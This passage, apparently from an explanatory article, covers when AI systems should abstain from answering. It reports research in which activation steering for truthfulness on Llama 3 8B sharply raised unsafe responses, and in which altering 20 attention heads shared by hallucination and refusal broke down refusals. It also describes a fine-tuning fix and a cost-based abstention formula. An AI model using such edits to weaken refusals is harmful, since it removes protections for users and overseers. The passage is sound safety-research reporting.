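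The effect on safety can be much larger. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B that made it hallucinate more, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The table shows the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and how often it gave unsafe responses to harmful requests from two safety tests.

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
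|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two published methods that edit a model's activations to make it more truthful also made it easier to misuse. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads that contribute both to hallucination and to refusing harmful requests. When they altered the 20 heads with the most overlap, refusals broke down.

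They propose protecting the features involved in refusal by removing, during fine-tuning, the part of each update that would change them. After training on common-sense questions, the protected model gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9% after a standard form of fine-tuning, and its average accuracy was about one percentage point lower. This test used ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not show that the same protection would work for the model in the table.

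None of this applies to chain-of-verification or an external cut-off, which don't change the model's internals. Son and colleagues found that knowledge refusals and safety refusals overlap, so training a model to abstain could have the opposite effect and make it refuse more harmless requests. Developers who edit or retrain a model should measure both kinds of change.

### A drug dose and a film suggestion

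The threshold rule sets the required confidence from the harm of a wrong answer, but it treats an abstention as costing nothing. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses c and a missed answer loses m. Answering is better when p − (1 − p)c > −m, which gives

p > (c − m)/(1 + c)

For a drug dose, c might be 99. If a pharmacist is available, m is close to 0 and the system needs 99% confidence. If nobody else can help and delay is dangerous, m might be 20, and the required confidence falls to 79%. For a film suggestion, c might be 0.25, since a poor choice wastes only an evening. With m = 0, 20% confidence is enough.

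A single cut-off of 90% would work badly for both doses and film suggestions. The system would give a dose with a 92% chance of being right, even though doing so loses 7 points on average. It would also withhold a film suggestion with a 60% chance of pleasing the user, which would have gained 0.5 points on average.

The same penalties determine how much checking is worthwhile. If a check catches 80% of errors, it prevents an average loss of about 6.3 points on the dose question (0.08 × 0.8 × 99) but only 0.08 on the film question. Fifteen model calls and the added delay may be reasonable for the dose question, even with some false alarms, but wasteful for the film question.

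A general chatbot has to identify the kind of question before it can choose a rule for when to abstain. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is not enough, because the frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested hardly responded to it. Software outside the model can apply a separate cut-off to each kind of question, but it can also misclassify them. For example, it might miss that "Can I take two of these?" is about dosage, because the question includes neither a drug name nor a number of milligrams.
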